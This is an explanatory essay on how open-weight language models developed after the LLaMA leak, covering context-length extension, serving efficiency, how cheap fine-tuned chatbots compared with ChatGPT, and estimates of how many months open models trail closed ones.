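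The failure comes from how LLaMA encodes word order. It groups the numbers in each key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. Some pairs turn quickly, and others so slowly that they complete only a small part of a turn in 2,048 tokens. Past that point, the slow pairs reach angles that did not occur in training.

In June 2023, a hobbyist known as kaiokendev found a simple fix, dividing every position by four. Token 8,000 then gets the angles of position 2,000, and token 8,001 gets those of position 2,000.25, which did not appear in training but lies between two positions that did. After a little fine-tuning, the model could use 8,000 tokens of context.

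Chen and colleagues at Meta had found the same method and learned of kaiokendev's blog post just before they published. They tested it on models of up to 65 billion parameters and contexts of up to 32,768 tokens, and gave a mathematical argument for why squeezing positions together is far more stable than going past the old limit. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning with this method, LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 6.95 with 8,192 tokens of context, slightly better than the original with 2,048. Without it, more than 10,000 steps of fine-tuning extended the usable context only from 2,048 tokens to 2,560. Meta used 32 A100s for the smaller jobs and 128 for the rest, while kaiokendev reached 8,000 tokens as a hobbyist.

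Dividing every position by four also makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart, because the fast pairs distinguish them. On Reddit, another volunteer, bloc97, posted an improvement that slows the slow pairs a lot and the fast ones hardly at all. It changed three lines of code and worked fairly well without fine-tuning. According to a blog post by EleutherAI, it did worse than plain division once people fine-tuned the model, and bloc97 proposed a correction on GitHub. A third volunteer, emozilla, suggested on Reddit that the program adjust the scaling as the conversation grows, to avoid worse results in short conversations.

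In September, bloc97 and emozilla combined these ideas in *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023), a paper published under their own names. It extended Llama 2 to 128,000 tokens with about a tenth of the training text that earlier methods had needed. By then, earlier methods by bloc97 or emozilla had appeared in Alibaba's Qwen 7B and Meta's Code Llama, though Meta used a different name for its version and may have arrived at it separately. OpenAI later used YaRN to reach 131,072 tokens in gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in 2025, according to its own description of them.

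Closed labs were not behind on long contexts. OpenAI announced a version of GPT-4 with a 32,768-token context in March 2023, and Anthropic announced a version of Claude with a 100,000-token context in May, a month before kaiokendev's post. Neither company explained how it had done this. The volunteers' achievement was to add long contexts cheaply to a model that somebody else had trained on shorter ones.

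### Which methods needed the leak

| Method | Date | Origin | Role of the leaked weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative decoding | March 2022; Google's version November 2022, DeepMind's February 2023 | Academic and corporate researchers | None |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | Stanford | None |
| Continuous batching (Orca) | July 2022 | Seoul National University and FriendliAI | None |
| GPTQ | October 2022 | Researchers in Austria and Switzerland | None; they tested it on OPT and BLOOM |
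| Multiquery cache layout and 8-bit weights for PaLM | November 2022 | Google | None |
| llama.cpp | March 2023 | Georgi Gerganov | He wrote it to run them |
| K-quants | April to June 2023 | Iwan Kawrakow and other volunteers | Volunteers tested them on LLaMA, but they work on other models |
| Position interpolation | June 2023 | kaiokendev; Meta independently | kaiokendev used LLaMA; Meta had its own copy |
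| bloc97's scaling | June 2023 | bloc97 | He tested it on LLaMA-7B |
| PagedAttention and vLLM | September 2023 (paper) | Berkeley and others | Slight; most tests used OPT |
| YaRN | September 2023 | Nous Research, EleutherAI and the University of Geneva | Slight; the main models were versions of Llama 2 |

Nearly all the methods that matter most to a company with many users were developed independently of the leak. The community's inventions are for people whose computers have little memory or who want to use a model beyond its designed limits. They are useful to many people, but they don't show that volunteers were ahead of closed labs at running a large service.

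### Google in 2022 and OpenAI in early 2023

A November 2022 paper by Pope and colleagues shows what closed labs could already do before the leak. They ran the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on 64 of Google's own chips, with weights compressed to 8 bits "without noticeable quality loss". With 64 conversations in a batch, each step took 28.5 milliseconds, so every user could get about 35 tokens a second. Four months later, Gerganov's first version of llama.cpp generated 16 tokens a second for one user, with a model 80 times smaller. The speeds aren't directly comparable, because Google used a supercomputer and Gerganov a laptop, but the paper does show that Google's researchers were already using quantisation.

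They also explained why a large service gains less from compression. With small batches, 8-bit weights cut the cost of a token by more than half, because most of the time went on fetching weights. With batches of 512, the compressed and uncompressed models cost about the same, because arithmetic was now the limit and the chips still did it with 16-bit numbers. They left the weights uncompressed in their cheapest setting. On a model that Nvidia had helped design, Google's software used its chips' capacity more fully than Nvidia's public library, FasterTransformer, at all but one of the speeds they compared.

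However, the paper describes tests on a research model and doesn't establish that Google's products ran this well. A lab can know how to do something and still be slow to sell it, and Sernau's worry was closer to that.

OpenAI, by contrast, released a cheaper product without explaining how it had cut the cost. On 1 March 2023, two days before the weights appeared on 4chan, it opened ChatGPT's model to outside developers (The Decoder, 2023). OpenAI said in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* that "a series of system-wide optimizations" had cut the cost of ChatGPT by 90% since December. It charged $0.002 per thousand tokens, a tenth of the price of its earlier GPT-3.5 models. This tenfold reduction in three months is larger than anything in the table or the roughly threefold saving that volunteers got from 4-bit weights later that month.

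Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of this came from better software. The company said that developers were getting the same model as ChatGPT's users, but it didn't say whether ChatGPT still used its December model. A smaller model would have been cheaper to run even without better serving software. ChatGPT had also become enormously popular in those months, and a busier service can fill larger batches, which lowers the cost of each request. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a research preview, so the original setup may have been wasteful. The price also doesn't prove what the service cost to run, because a company with rich backers can sell at a loss.

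The announcement contains one hint about methods. OpenAI offered large customers reserved computers on which they could choose how heavily to load the system, and noted that "higher load improves throughput but makes each request slower", which is the trade-off that batching produces. The company suggested that this would make financial sense for customers using more than about 450 million tokens a day, which would have cost $900 at the new price.

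The evidence is mostly against the claim that closed labs were slower at making models efficient. Closed labs had batching, compression and speculative decoding before the leak, and OpenAI had already made its largest announced saving. The claim is true for running models on ordinary laptops and phones, which volunteers achieved in days and no closed lab had offered. But closed labs had little reason to try, since they sell access to models on their own machines.

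Publication also favours the closed labs. OpenAI can use FlashAttention or YaRN the day after it appears, without telling anyone. Volunteers can use only what the labs choose to publish or what they can work out for themselves. In 2022 the published work gave them a great deal, because Google still described its methods in detail. If the labs publish less, they can still use public inventions while keeping more of their own private.

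### If nobody had leaked LLaMA

Anyone could already download OPT and BLOOM in March 2023, and those models were good enough for researchers to invent GPTQ or PagedAttention. But OPT and BLOOM suited hobbyists poorly, for the same reasons that made LLaMA popular. They also don't encode positions by rotation, so kaiokendev's trick wouldn't have worked on them. It could have worked on GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, two earlier open models that do.

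A better open model would have arrived soon even without the leak. One from the United Arab Emirates appeared within three months, and Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, four and a half months after the leak. Judging by those dates alone, the leak brought the hobbyists' work forward by roughly three to five months. That would be a modest effect on the technology but a large one on its timing, since the memo and the Senate letter were both written in those months.

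The estimate assumes that Meta would have released Llama 2 on the same date and terms without the leak, which may be wrong. Meta had watched thousands of people improve its model for free, which Sernau thought was very valuable to the company, and it may have relaxed its licence partly for that reason. It is equally possible that Meta had planned a commercial release all along. The leak could therefore have mattered more than the release dates suggest, but more by influencing Meta's decisions than by producing any particular technique.

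LLaMA clearly changed how people distribute models. Jørgensen (2025), in *Resource-Efficient Language Models*, writes that publishing quantised copies became common after early releases of modest size such as Llama and Mistral. By March 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than 1.5 million models, many of them quantised. A month later Google released versions of its open Gemma 3 models trained to work at low precision, so that they would run on home computers. LLaMA also gave academics a model to experiment on. The survey *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024) compares speculative decoding methods, which guess ahead, on Vicuna-33B, a descendant of LLaMA. On one set of tests, the original method made the model 1.8 times faster, and a newer one, EAGLE, made it 2.8 times faster.

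### Serving models in 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek, which publishes its model weights, has given the most detailed account of a working commercial service. Over a week at the end of February 2025, it released several pieces of its serving software, and on 1 March it described how the whole system ran its V3 and R1 models.

These are mixture-of-experts models, which makes batching harder. Each token uses only 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so on average an expert handles one token in 32, and a server needs a batch 32 times larger to reuse each weight as much. To write answers, DeepSeek spread the experts across groups of 144 chips, with two experts per layer on each chip, and combined tokens from a huge number of conversations to keep every expert busy. It read prompts on separate groups of 32 chips, because reading is limited by arithmetic and writing by memory. It also saved caches to disk,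 and 56% of the prompt tokens it received in one day matched text it had already processed.

Each eight-chip server generated about 14,800 tokens a second, while a typical user received 20 to 22. DeepSeek estimated that renting the chips at $2 an hour each would have cost $87,072 a day, and that the same traffic would have brought in $562,027 at R1's full price. Its real income was much lower, because it gave away its chatbot and discounted some of its other services. Still, DeepSeek ran an efficient service with less advanced chips than its American rivals had, and it told competitors how it did so. No hobbyist could have run the system, which used about 1,800 chips on average.

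Open software does less well in newer measurements, but they give no reason to think it is far behind. The blog post *How fast can an LLM go?*, last revised in July 2026, calculates the maximum speeds that a chip's bandwidth and arithmetic capacity allow for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, then compares them with published benchmarks. Two H100s serving 64 users, for instance, could generate at most about 5,000 tokens a second. Most of the benchmarked setups reached 20% to 50% of their maximum speeds.

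A similar calculation is possible for Google's 2022 test. With 8-bit weights and 64 conversations, PaLM's chips had to fetch about 574 GB for each step, which would take 7.5 milliseconds at full bandwidth. Each step actually took 28.5 milliseconds, so the chips reached 26% of the ceiling, which is within the range for today's open software. Google had the harder task of coordinating 64 chips, so its engineers may well have been better. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose how close they come to the ceiling now. The speeds and prices customers see also depend on model size, batch size and profit margin, which the companies don't publish.

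Han and Qu tried to measure how much each method contributed to open serving. On four mid-range Nvidia cards, they compared a standard setup for Llama 3.1 8B with vLLM, running vLLM first with 16-bit weights and then with weights that GPTQ had compressed to 4 bits. Switching to vLLM made the model 1.9 times faster. Compressing the weights and running them with specialised code made it another 1.36 times faster, or 2.58 times in total. Compression also let each card serve about four times as many users before running out of memory. But with less suitable code, the compressed model ran slower than the uncompressed one. Han and Qu used only ten short prompts, so the exact figures may not carry over to real traffic, but the results fit Google's finding that compression speeds up a busy server less than a laptop.

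They also warn that such numbers are easily inflated. A less careful comparison of the same programs, with different batching and different ways of choosing words, gave a 10.6-fold speedup. Most of the gains that developers advertise for serving software combine the effects of several changes in this way.

Companies now do much of this work. Nvidia develops TensorRT-LLM, a serving program for its own chips. Hugging Face develops another serving program, Text Generation Inference, and has taken in the company behind llama.cpp. Several of the researchers who criticised vLLM's paging worked at Microsoft, which has invested heavily in OpenAI. Nvidia sells more chips when models are cheap to run, whoever trained them, and Hugging Face gains when people use the models it hosts. Both therefore have a reason to keep paying for open serving software, even if neither ever trains a model that beats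 the closed labs' best.

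## Whether cheap fine-tuned models matched ChatGPT

In the memo that Patel and Ahmad published, Sernau wrote that the best fine-tuned open models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". He relied on results that the models' developers had announced in the six weeks after the leak. If he was right, anyone could match OpenAI's chatbot for a few hundred dollars. But each developer used a different test, and most of the tests measured whether people or GPT-4 liked the answers, not whether the answers were correct.

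### From continuing text to answering questions

LLaMA was trained to continue a passage, so when a user asked it a question, it might answer or it might write more questions in the same style, because on web pages a question can be followed by either. Instruction tuning fixes this by fine-tuning the model on thousands of requests paired with good answers. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but developers often count only its errors on the answers, so that it learns to write answers rather than requests.

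In one example from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, its instruction-tuned version, for three ways in which the US Federal Reserve buying bonds affects daily life. LLaMA wrote "increasing the money supply" three times with small variations, while Vicuna wrote three clear paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, which they used as a judge, called Vicuna's answer relevant and accurate. But Vicuna had written that mortgage rates may go up when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, when in fact buying bonds tends to push rates down.

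### Fine-tuning with less memory

Training a model takes far more memory than running it, because for every weight the program also stores the latest correction and running averages of earlier ones. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) puts the total for LLaMA-65B at more than 780 GB, or about 12 bytes per weight.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, avoided most of this by leaving the original weights alone. If **W**₀ is one of the model's weight matrices, the fine-tuned model uses

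**W** = **W**₀ + **BA**

where **B** is tall and thin and **A** is short and wide. Training changes only **B** and **A**. Suppose **W**₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the rank is 8. Then **B** has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, **A** has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and each contains 32,768 numbers. Training therefore adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, and the program needs running averages only for those. **B** starts as all zeros, so the model behaves normally until training begins to change it.

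LoRA cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. With a rank of 4 and corrections to only some of the matrices, it also cut the saved file from 350 GB to 35 MB. Users can add the correction **BA** to the original weights before running the model, so it runs as fast as before. They can also share the small file without the model itself, which Sernau thought freed them from Meta's licence.

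QLoRA combines this with quantisation. It stores the frozen weights in 4 bits, converts each matrix to 16 bits when it is used in a calculation, and keeps **B** and **A** in 16 bits. Most trained weights lie close to zero, so QLoRA's format puts more of its 16 possible values there, whereas Gerganov's Q4_0 format spaces them evenly. QLoRA also compresses the scales, which saves about 3 GB on a 65-billion-parameter model. Kawrakow had proposed much the same for llama.cpp a month earlier. If a long passage needs more memory than the graphics chip has, the program temporarily moves some of its running averages to the computer's ordinary memory.

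With these changes, Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-65B on one 48 GB chip. Across four sizes of LLaMA and two datasets, the resulting models averaged 53.1% on MMLU, compared with 53.0% for LoRA on 16-bit weights. They had to add corrections to all the matrices in every layer, because the usual practice of correcting only some gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning. They also lacked the resources to compare the two largest models with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025), a survey, describes QLoRA as a standard technique among LLaMA's users.

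LoRA was less important to the early chatbots than Sernau suggests in his memo. Vicuna and Stanford's original Alpaca both changed all of LLaMA's weights, using eight A100s. They were cheap mainly because their developers trained them on so little text. LoRA let people do similar work at home, as the programmer Eric Wang did when he reproduced Alpaca within hours on one gaming card.

### What the famous scores measured

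The table covers the four chatbots that Sernau cited and Guanaco, which Dettmers and colleagues released later in May. All dates are in 2023.

| Model | Training data | Cost | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, 13 March | 52,000 instructions and answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | Under $600 | Its five student authors | 90 wins to 89 against text-davinci-003 |
| Vicuna-13B, 30 March | 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT's users had shared | About $300 | GPT-4, on 80 questions | 92% of ChatGPT's total score |
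| Koala-13B, 3 April | Shared ChatGPT conversations and public datasets | Under $100 | About 100 crowd workers | Won or tied against ChatGPT more than half the time |
| OpenAssistant, 15 April | Conversations written and rated by volunteers | Unpaid work and donated computing | People choosing between answers | Preferred 48.3% of the time, ChatGPT 51.7% |
| Guanaco-65B, May | About 9,000 examples from OpenAssistant's data | 24 hours on one chip | GPT-4, on Vicuna's 80 questions | 99.3% of ChatGPT's score |

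In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) reported a near-tie between their model and text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, but did not compare it with ChatGPT. The students who judged the answers didn't know which model had written which, but 179 comparisons are too few to establish a tie, since the result is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 43% to 58%. They also reported that Alpaca seemed especially prone to making things up, and it named the wrong city as Tanzania's capital.

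Vicuna's "90%" was a ratio of scores given by GPT-4, which awarded each answer up to ten points. Over 80 questions, Vicuna got 638 points and ChatGPT got 693. Even LLaMA-13B, which could barely hold a conversation, got 513 points in its own match with Vicuna, or 74% of ChatGPT's total. Scores also depended on the opponent, since the same Vicuna answers earned 704 points next to Alpaca's and 638 next to ChatGPT's. The Vicuna Team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" in a footnote and warned that GPT-4 was bad at judging maths and code. Sernau also called the method "suspect", but in his timeline he credited Vicuna with "parity" with Google's Bard, referring to Vicuna's 655.5 points and Bard's 664 in the same test.

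Human judges compared Koala with ChatGPT on real requests that people had posted online. *Koala* (Geng, Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) adds ties to wins in its main result, so ChatGPT may still have won more often than Koala did. The researchers had also removed all coding questions, because crowd workers couldn't reliably check the answers. Sernau's heading for this result said that real humans "can't tell the difference", but the judges had only been asked which answer they preferred.

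OpenAssistant was the most independent of the five projects. More than 13,500 volunteers contributed to its set of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, about 95% of them written by people. The 48.3% figure comes from Sernau's memo. Later results in Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), *OpenAssistant Conversations*, depended heavily on the test. One OpenAssistant model, built on the 40-billion-parameter Falcon from the United Arab Emirates, scored 1,192 to ChatGPT's 1,110 in a rating based on Vicuna's method, but only 0.09 to ChatGPT's 0.72 on HumanEval, a test of writing working code.

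Guanaco's score of 99.3% of ChatGPT's marks had a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points either way. It was the average of 101.9%, which GPT-4 gave when it read Guanaco's answer first, and 96.7%, which it gave when it read ChatGPT's first. GPT-4 itself scored only 114.5% on the same scale, so readers can learn little from Guanaco's score about how far Guanaco was from the best closed model.

Human raters rated Guanaco even more highly than GPT-4 did. Their votes implied that it would beat ChatGPT about 65% of the time on Vicuna's questions. But they also ranked the 7-billion-parameter Guanaco third out of eight chatbots, while GPT-4 ranked it last. Dettmers and colleagues disagreed among themselves about many of the answers, and concluded that existing chatbot benchmarks were not trustworthy. On MMLU, Guanaco-65B scored 62.2%, slightly below the 63.4% LLaMA-65B scored before fine-tuning.

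The QLoRA researchers also looked for weaknesses by hand and found that Guanaco was weakest at maths. Asked to factorise 1,833, it replied that the number was prime, then gave factors that multiply to 306. The paper's correction, 3 × 17 × 43, is also wrong, because it equals 2,193. The right answer is 3 × 13 × 47. If specialists can miss an error like this in their own paper, crowd workers who compare long answers for a few minutes will miss many more.

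### The False Promise study

The whole *Koala* team soon helped run a more careful test. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined whether training a weaker model on ChatGPT's answers gave it ChatGPT's abilities. They cited the Google memo as an example of the belief that closed models would soon have no advantage.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and the two smallest LLaMA models on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Most of the data came from conversations that ChatGPT's users had shared, and the rest from a research collection and chat servers. They also had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, to compare copying ChatGPT in general with copying a single skill.

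About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends but were slightly more favourable to ChatGPT.

Standard tests gave a very different result. Training on general conversations didn't raise the models' scores on MMLU, HumanEval or Natural Questions (a test of factual knowledge), and sometimes lowered them. Adding more conversations didn't help, but using a larger base model did. The table shows the scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

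| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's short factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

To explain why the crowd workers had been so impressed, Gudibande and colleagues measured style. When ChatGPT used a list, the original LLaMA used one 13% of the time. The model with the most imitation data did so 81% of the time, nearly matching the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers with an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitator both explained the difference between two machine-learning methods with an overview, a list and a summary, but the imitator's explanation was completely wrong, while ChatGPT's was mostly right.

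They concluded that a model's knowledge and ability come mostly from its original training, and that light fine-tuning mainly changes how it presents that knowledge. They argued that imitating ChatGPT on every kind of task would take far more data than anyone had collected, so developers of open models should build better base models instead. In *Koala*, less than two months earlier, the same researchers had suggested that carefully chosen data might help more than increasing model size, but they had already warned that small models might pick up the confident style of large ones before becoming as accurate.

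Imitating style can still be useful. The imitation models also learned from ChatGPT to refuse offensive requests, and they wrote less toxic text than LLaMA. A developer with a strong base model could therefore get a polite, well-behaved chatbot without paying people to write training examples.

### Objections to the study

The study's results on Natural Questions show that imitation can teach a narrow skill. With only 6,000 examples, LLaMA-13B closed nearly two thirds of its gap with ChatGPT. But some of that gain may come from format. The test counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected words, so training on short replies can raise a model's score and training on long, chatty ones can lower it, even if its factual knowledge stays the same. The drop after general training therefore doesn't prove that the models forgot facts.

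Zheng and colleagues, most of whom had worked on Vicuna, found that training on general conversations could improve a model's knowledge after all. The table shows LLaMA-7B's results as they trained it on more of these conversations. MT-Bench is their own test, in which GPT-4 marks answers to 80 two-part questions out of ten.

| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | – | 35.2% | 2.74 |
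| Vicuna-7B, 3,000 selected conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3% | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B, single-turn data | 184 million | 44.1% | 6.04 |
| Vicuna-7B, all data | 370 million | 47.1% | 6.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 70.0% | 7.94 |

Training on the smallest dataset earned nearly all the marks that GPT-4 would give, and 77 times as much data added almost nothing to them. That supports the claim that models learn style quickly. But the MMLU score rose by 12 points with more data, which contradicts the claim that more imitation data doesn't help. Most of the gap to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, remained. LLaMA-13B improved by only 5 points, from 47.0% to 52.1%.

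The two studies' results may differ because the researchers trained their models differently. Gudibande and colleagues report a learning rate of 0.002. The learning rate sets how much each batch of text changes a model's weights, and theirs was 40 times the highest that Dettmers and colleagues tried when they fine-tuned all of LLaMA-7B's weights. If the figure isn't a misprint, such large changes could have damaged knowledge the model already had. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT's training data may have included some of the test questions, and that they copied ChatGPT's answers in a simple way, without reinforcement learning or any attempt to choose the most useful questions.

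This is consistent with the advice in "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" to start from a better base model. Guanaco-65B was within 8 points of GPT-3.5 on MMLU, and its base model was five times the size of the largest one tested in that paper. The score came from Meta's original training rather than from one day of fine-tuning.

### Better judges

MT-Bench included more maths, coding and reasoning than casual conversation does, and its follow-up questions made it harder for a model to succeed with one polished reply. When Zheng and colleagues matched six models against one another on MT-Bench, Vicuna-13B won 47.5% of its contests on humanities questions, not far behind GPT-3.5's 53.8%, but only 18.0% in maths, compared with 63.8% for GPT-3.5.

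"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" also reported errors by models acting as judges. GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time when the order of two very similar answers was swapped. Adding reworded copies of a list's items to an answer fooled Claude and GPT-3.5 in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%. On maths questions, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials, including on some questions it could solve on its own. The failures fell to 3 when it first wrote its own solution and consulted it while judging.

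Despite these faults, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time when neither called a tie, compared with 81% among the experts themselves. Agreement fell to about 70% when the models were similar in strength, so GPT-4's judgments are least reliable for testing claims that two chatbots are equal. They also can't correct errors that people and GPT-4 share, such as trusting a confident tone.

Zheng and colleagues also collected public votes through Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put their own questions to two unnamed models and choose the better answer. It gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month. In a sample of about 3,000, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 87% of the time when neither called a tie. Some of the same researchers later selected 500 hard questions from the site for an automatic test, Arena-Hard, which matched human votes better than other common automatic tests,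 according to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). Judging is still difficult for models, and a judge based on GPT-4o scored between 51% and 75%, depending on the subject, on *JudgeBench* (2024), a test of model judges. Developers have since trained models specially for judging, but *FairJudge* (2026) still lists reliability on new kinds of material as an open problem.

### Learning from stronger models by 2026

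Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, works much better than it did in 2023. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that it can cut the compute needed to reach a given broad level of ability several-fold. The savings can be far larger on a narrow subject such as competition maths, as when DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller ones. Part of the reason may be that models like R1 write out their reasoning, so the smaller model can learn from the method as well as the answer.

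The developers also use more data and better base models, as Gudibande and colleagues had said they would need to. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, 27 times the largest amount in the 2023 study. "False promise" is therefore too pessimistic a verdict on distillation in general, though it was fair for the cheap chatbots of spring 2023.

Models that people like almost equally can still differ in how much they know. Voters preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that depend on remembering many facts. Epoch AI also finds that distillation works less well as the student model gets smaller, and doubts that distillation can make up for having a tenth of a leading lab's compute. It acknowledges that these are rough estimates from scattered evidence.

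### How much of the memo's claim survives

Sernau was largely right about how the models came across in short, everyday conversations. Crowd workers often liked a chatbot fine-tuned for $100 or $300 as much as ChatGPT, and that may have been enough for someone who wanted help with a letter or a blog post. He was also right that small teams could make a raw model useful within days, which only a few companies had been doing until shortly before.

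Sernau was wrong to treat this as near-equality in ability. The same models were far behind ChatGPT on facts, code and maths, and more fine-tuning data had not made up for their weaker base models. ChatGPT was also no longer the best closed model, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March. Even Guanaco-65B, which came out after Sernau wrote his memo, would have beaten GPT-4 only about 30% of the time, judging by human votes.

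The cheap chatbots did threaten some companies, though. Gudibande and colleagues thought a business was easy to copy if all it had was somebody else's base model and its own fine-tuning data. OpenAI and Google were better protected because they had trained stronger base models, but only as long as nobody released an equally good one.

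## How many months open models have trailed closed ones

Open-weight models have so far caught up with leading closed models after a delay, and by then the closed labs have usually released something better. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. The performance gap is the difference in score between the best closed and best open-weight models on a given date. Estimates of the lag since 2024 range from about two months to about a year, and much of that spread comes from how people measure it.

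### A worked example

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It fits a single statistical model to all the results, which puts AI models on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The table shows ECI scores, as of May 2026, for the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6 and some closed models from around the same time.

| Model | Weights | Release date | ECI |
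|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 11 December 2025 | 153.72 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Closed | 5 February 2026 | 155.89 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Closed | 5 March 2026 | 157.73 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Closed | 23 April 2026 | 159.35 |

Kimi K2.6 scores higher than GPT-5 but lower than Gemini 3 Pro. Going by the models in the table, closed labs first passed Kimi K2.6's level on 18 November 2025. Moonshot released the model 153 days later, so the lag was five months.

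Small changes to this rule change the lag a lot. Counting from the release of GPT-5, the closed model in the table with the score closest to Kimi K2.6's, gives a lag of 256 days, or more than eight months. But the scores are only estimates, and Kimi K2.6 is about two points below GPT-5.2. If those two count as equal, the first clearly better closed model is GPT-5.3 Codex, and the lag is 74 days.

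Both the lag and the performance gap also depend on the date of measurement. A model's lag grows by a day every day, so Kimi K2.6 was 191 days behind by 28 May. The performance gap jumps when a new model comes out. It was 6.1 points on the day Kimi K2.6 came out and 7.8 points three days later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro.

### Epoch AI's overall estimates

In 2024, before it had the ECI, Epoch AI compared benchmark scores and training compute and estimated that open models lagged by about one year. In October 2025, it used the ECI and found an average lag of three months and an average gap of about 7 points. In May 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points.

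The three-month figure is an average for January 2023 to October 2025, so it covers much of the period for which Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of about a year. The figures therefore don't show that the lag fell sharply in 2025 and then grew slightly, even though they seem to. Some lags were also longer than three months. In the May 2026 data, the original GPT-4 scores 126.0, while Yi-34B, a strong open-weight model released almost eight months later, scores 117.4.

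The May estimate covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the leading model was not significantly better. To test significance, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores. An open model had caught up if it ranked ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

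Six months is probably the better figure. Epoch AI calculates that the top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, closing an 8-point gap takes about seven months. The gap has a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points, so its rise from 7 to 8 since the previous estimate means little.

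Non-reasoning models improved by only about 6 points a year. At that pace, closing the same gap would take 16 months, so faster progress alone could explain a much shorter lag.

Epoch AI hasn't published a newer overall estimate, though the best closed models have improved a good deal since May. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 166 on the ECI.

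### One model, several lags

The Intelligence Index is a combined score published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses it to measure how many months open-weight models trailed closed ones, counting only models that beat every earlier open-weight model. The shortest lag was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026.

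CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the same model about eight months behind. It tested models on nine benchmarks in five fields, from mathematics to cyberattacks, and gave each field equal weight. Its method comes from school testing. Each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

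CAISI fitted these scores to the results and scaled them so that each 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would therefore solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of solving.

The table compares lags for three open-weight models. The ECI figure for DeepSeek V3 comes from the scores and release dates in Epoch AI's October 2025 data.

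| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | ECI | o1-preview | 3.5 months |
| DeepSeek V3 | Intelligence Index | Claude 3 Opus | 9.8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's own selection | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Intelligence Index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's benchmarks | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
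| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's benchmarks | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |

The Intelligence Index gives DeepSeek V3 a much longer lag than the ECI does, so it doesn't always favour open models. But the two most recent models do far better on it than on CAISI's tests. Part of the difference arises because CAISI counts from the release of the closed model that performs most similarly, but the choice of tests probably matters more.

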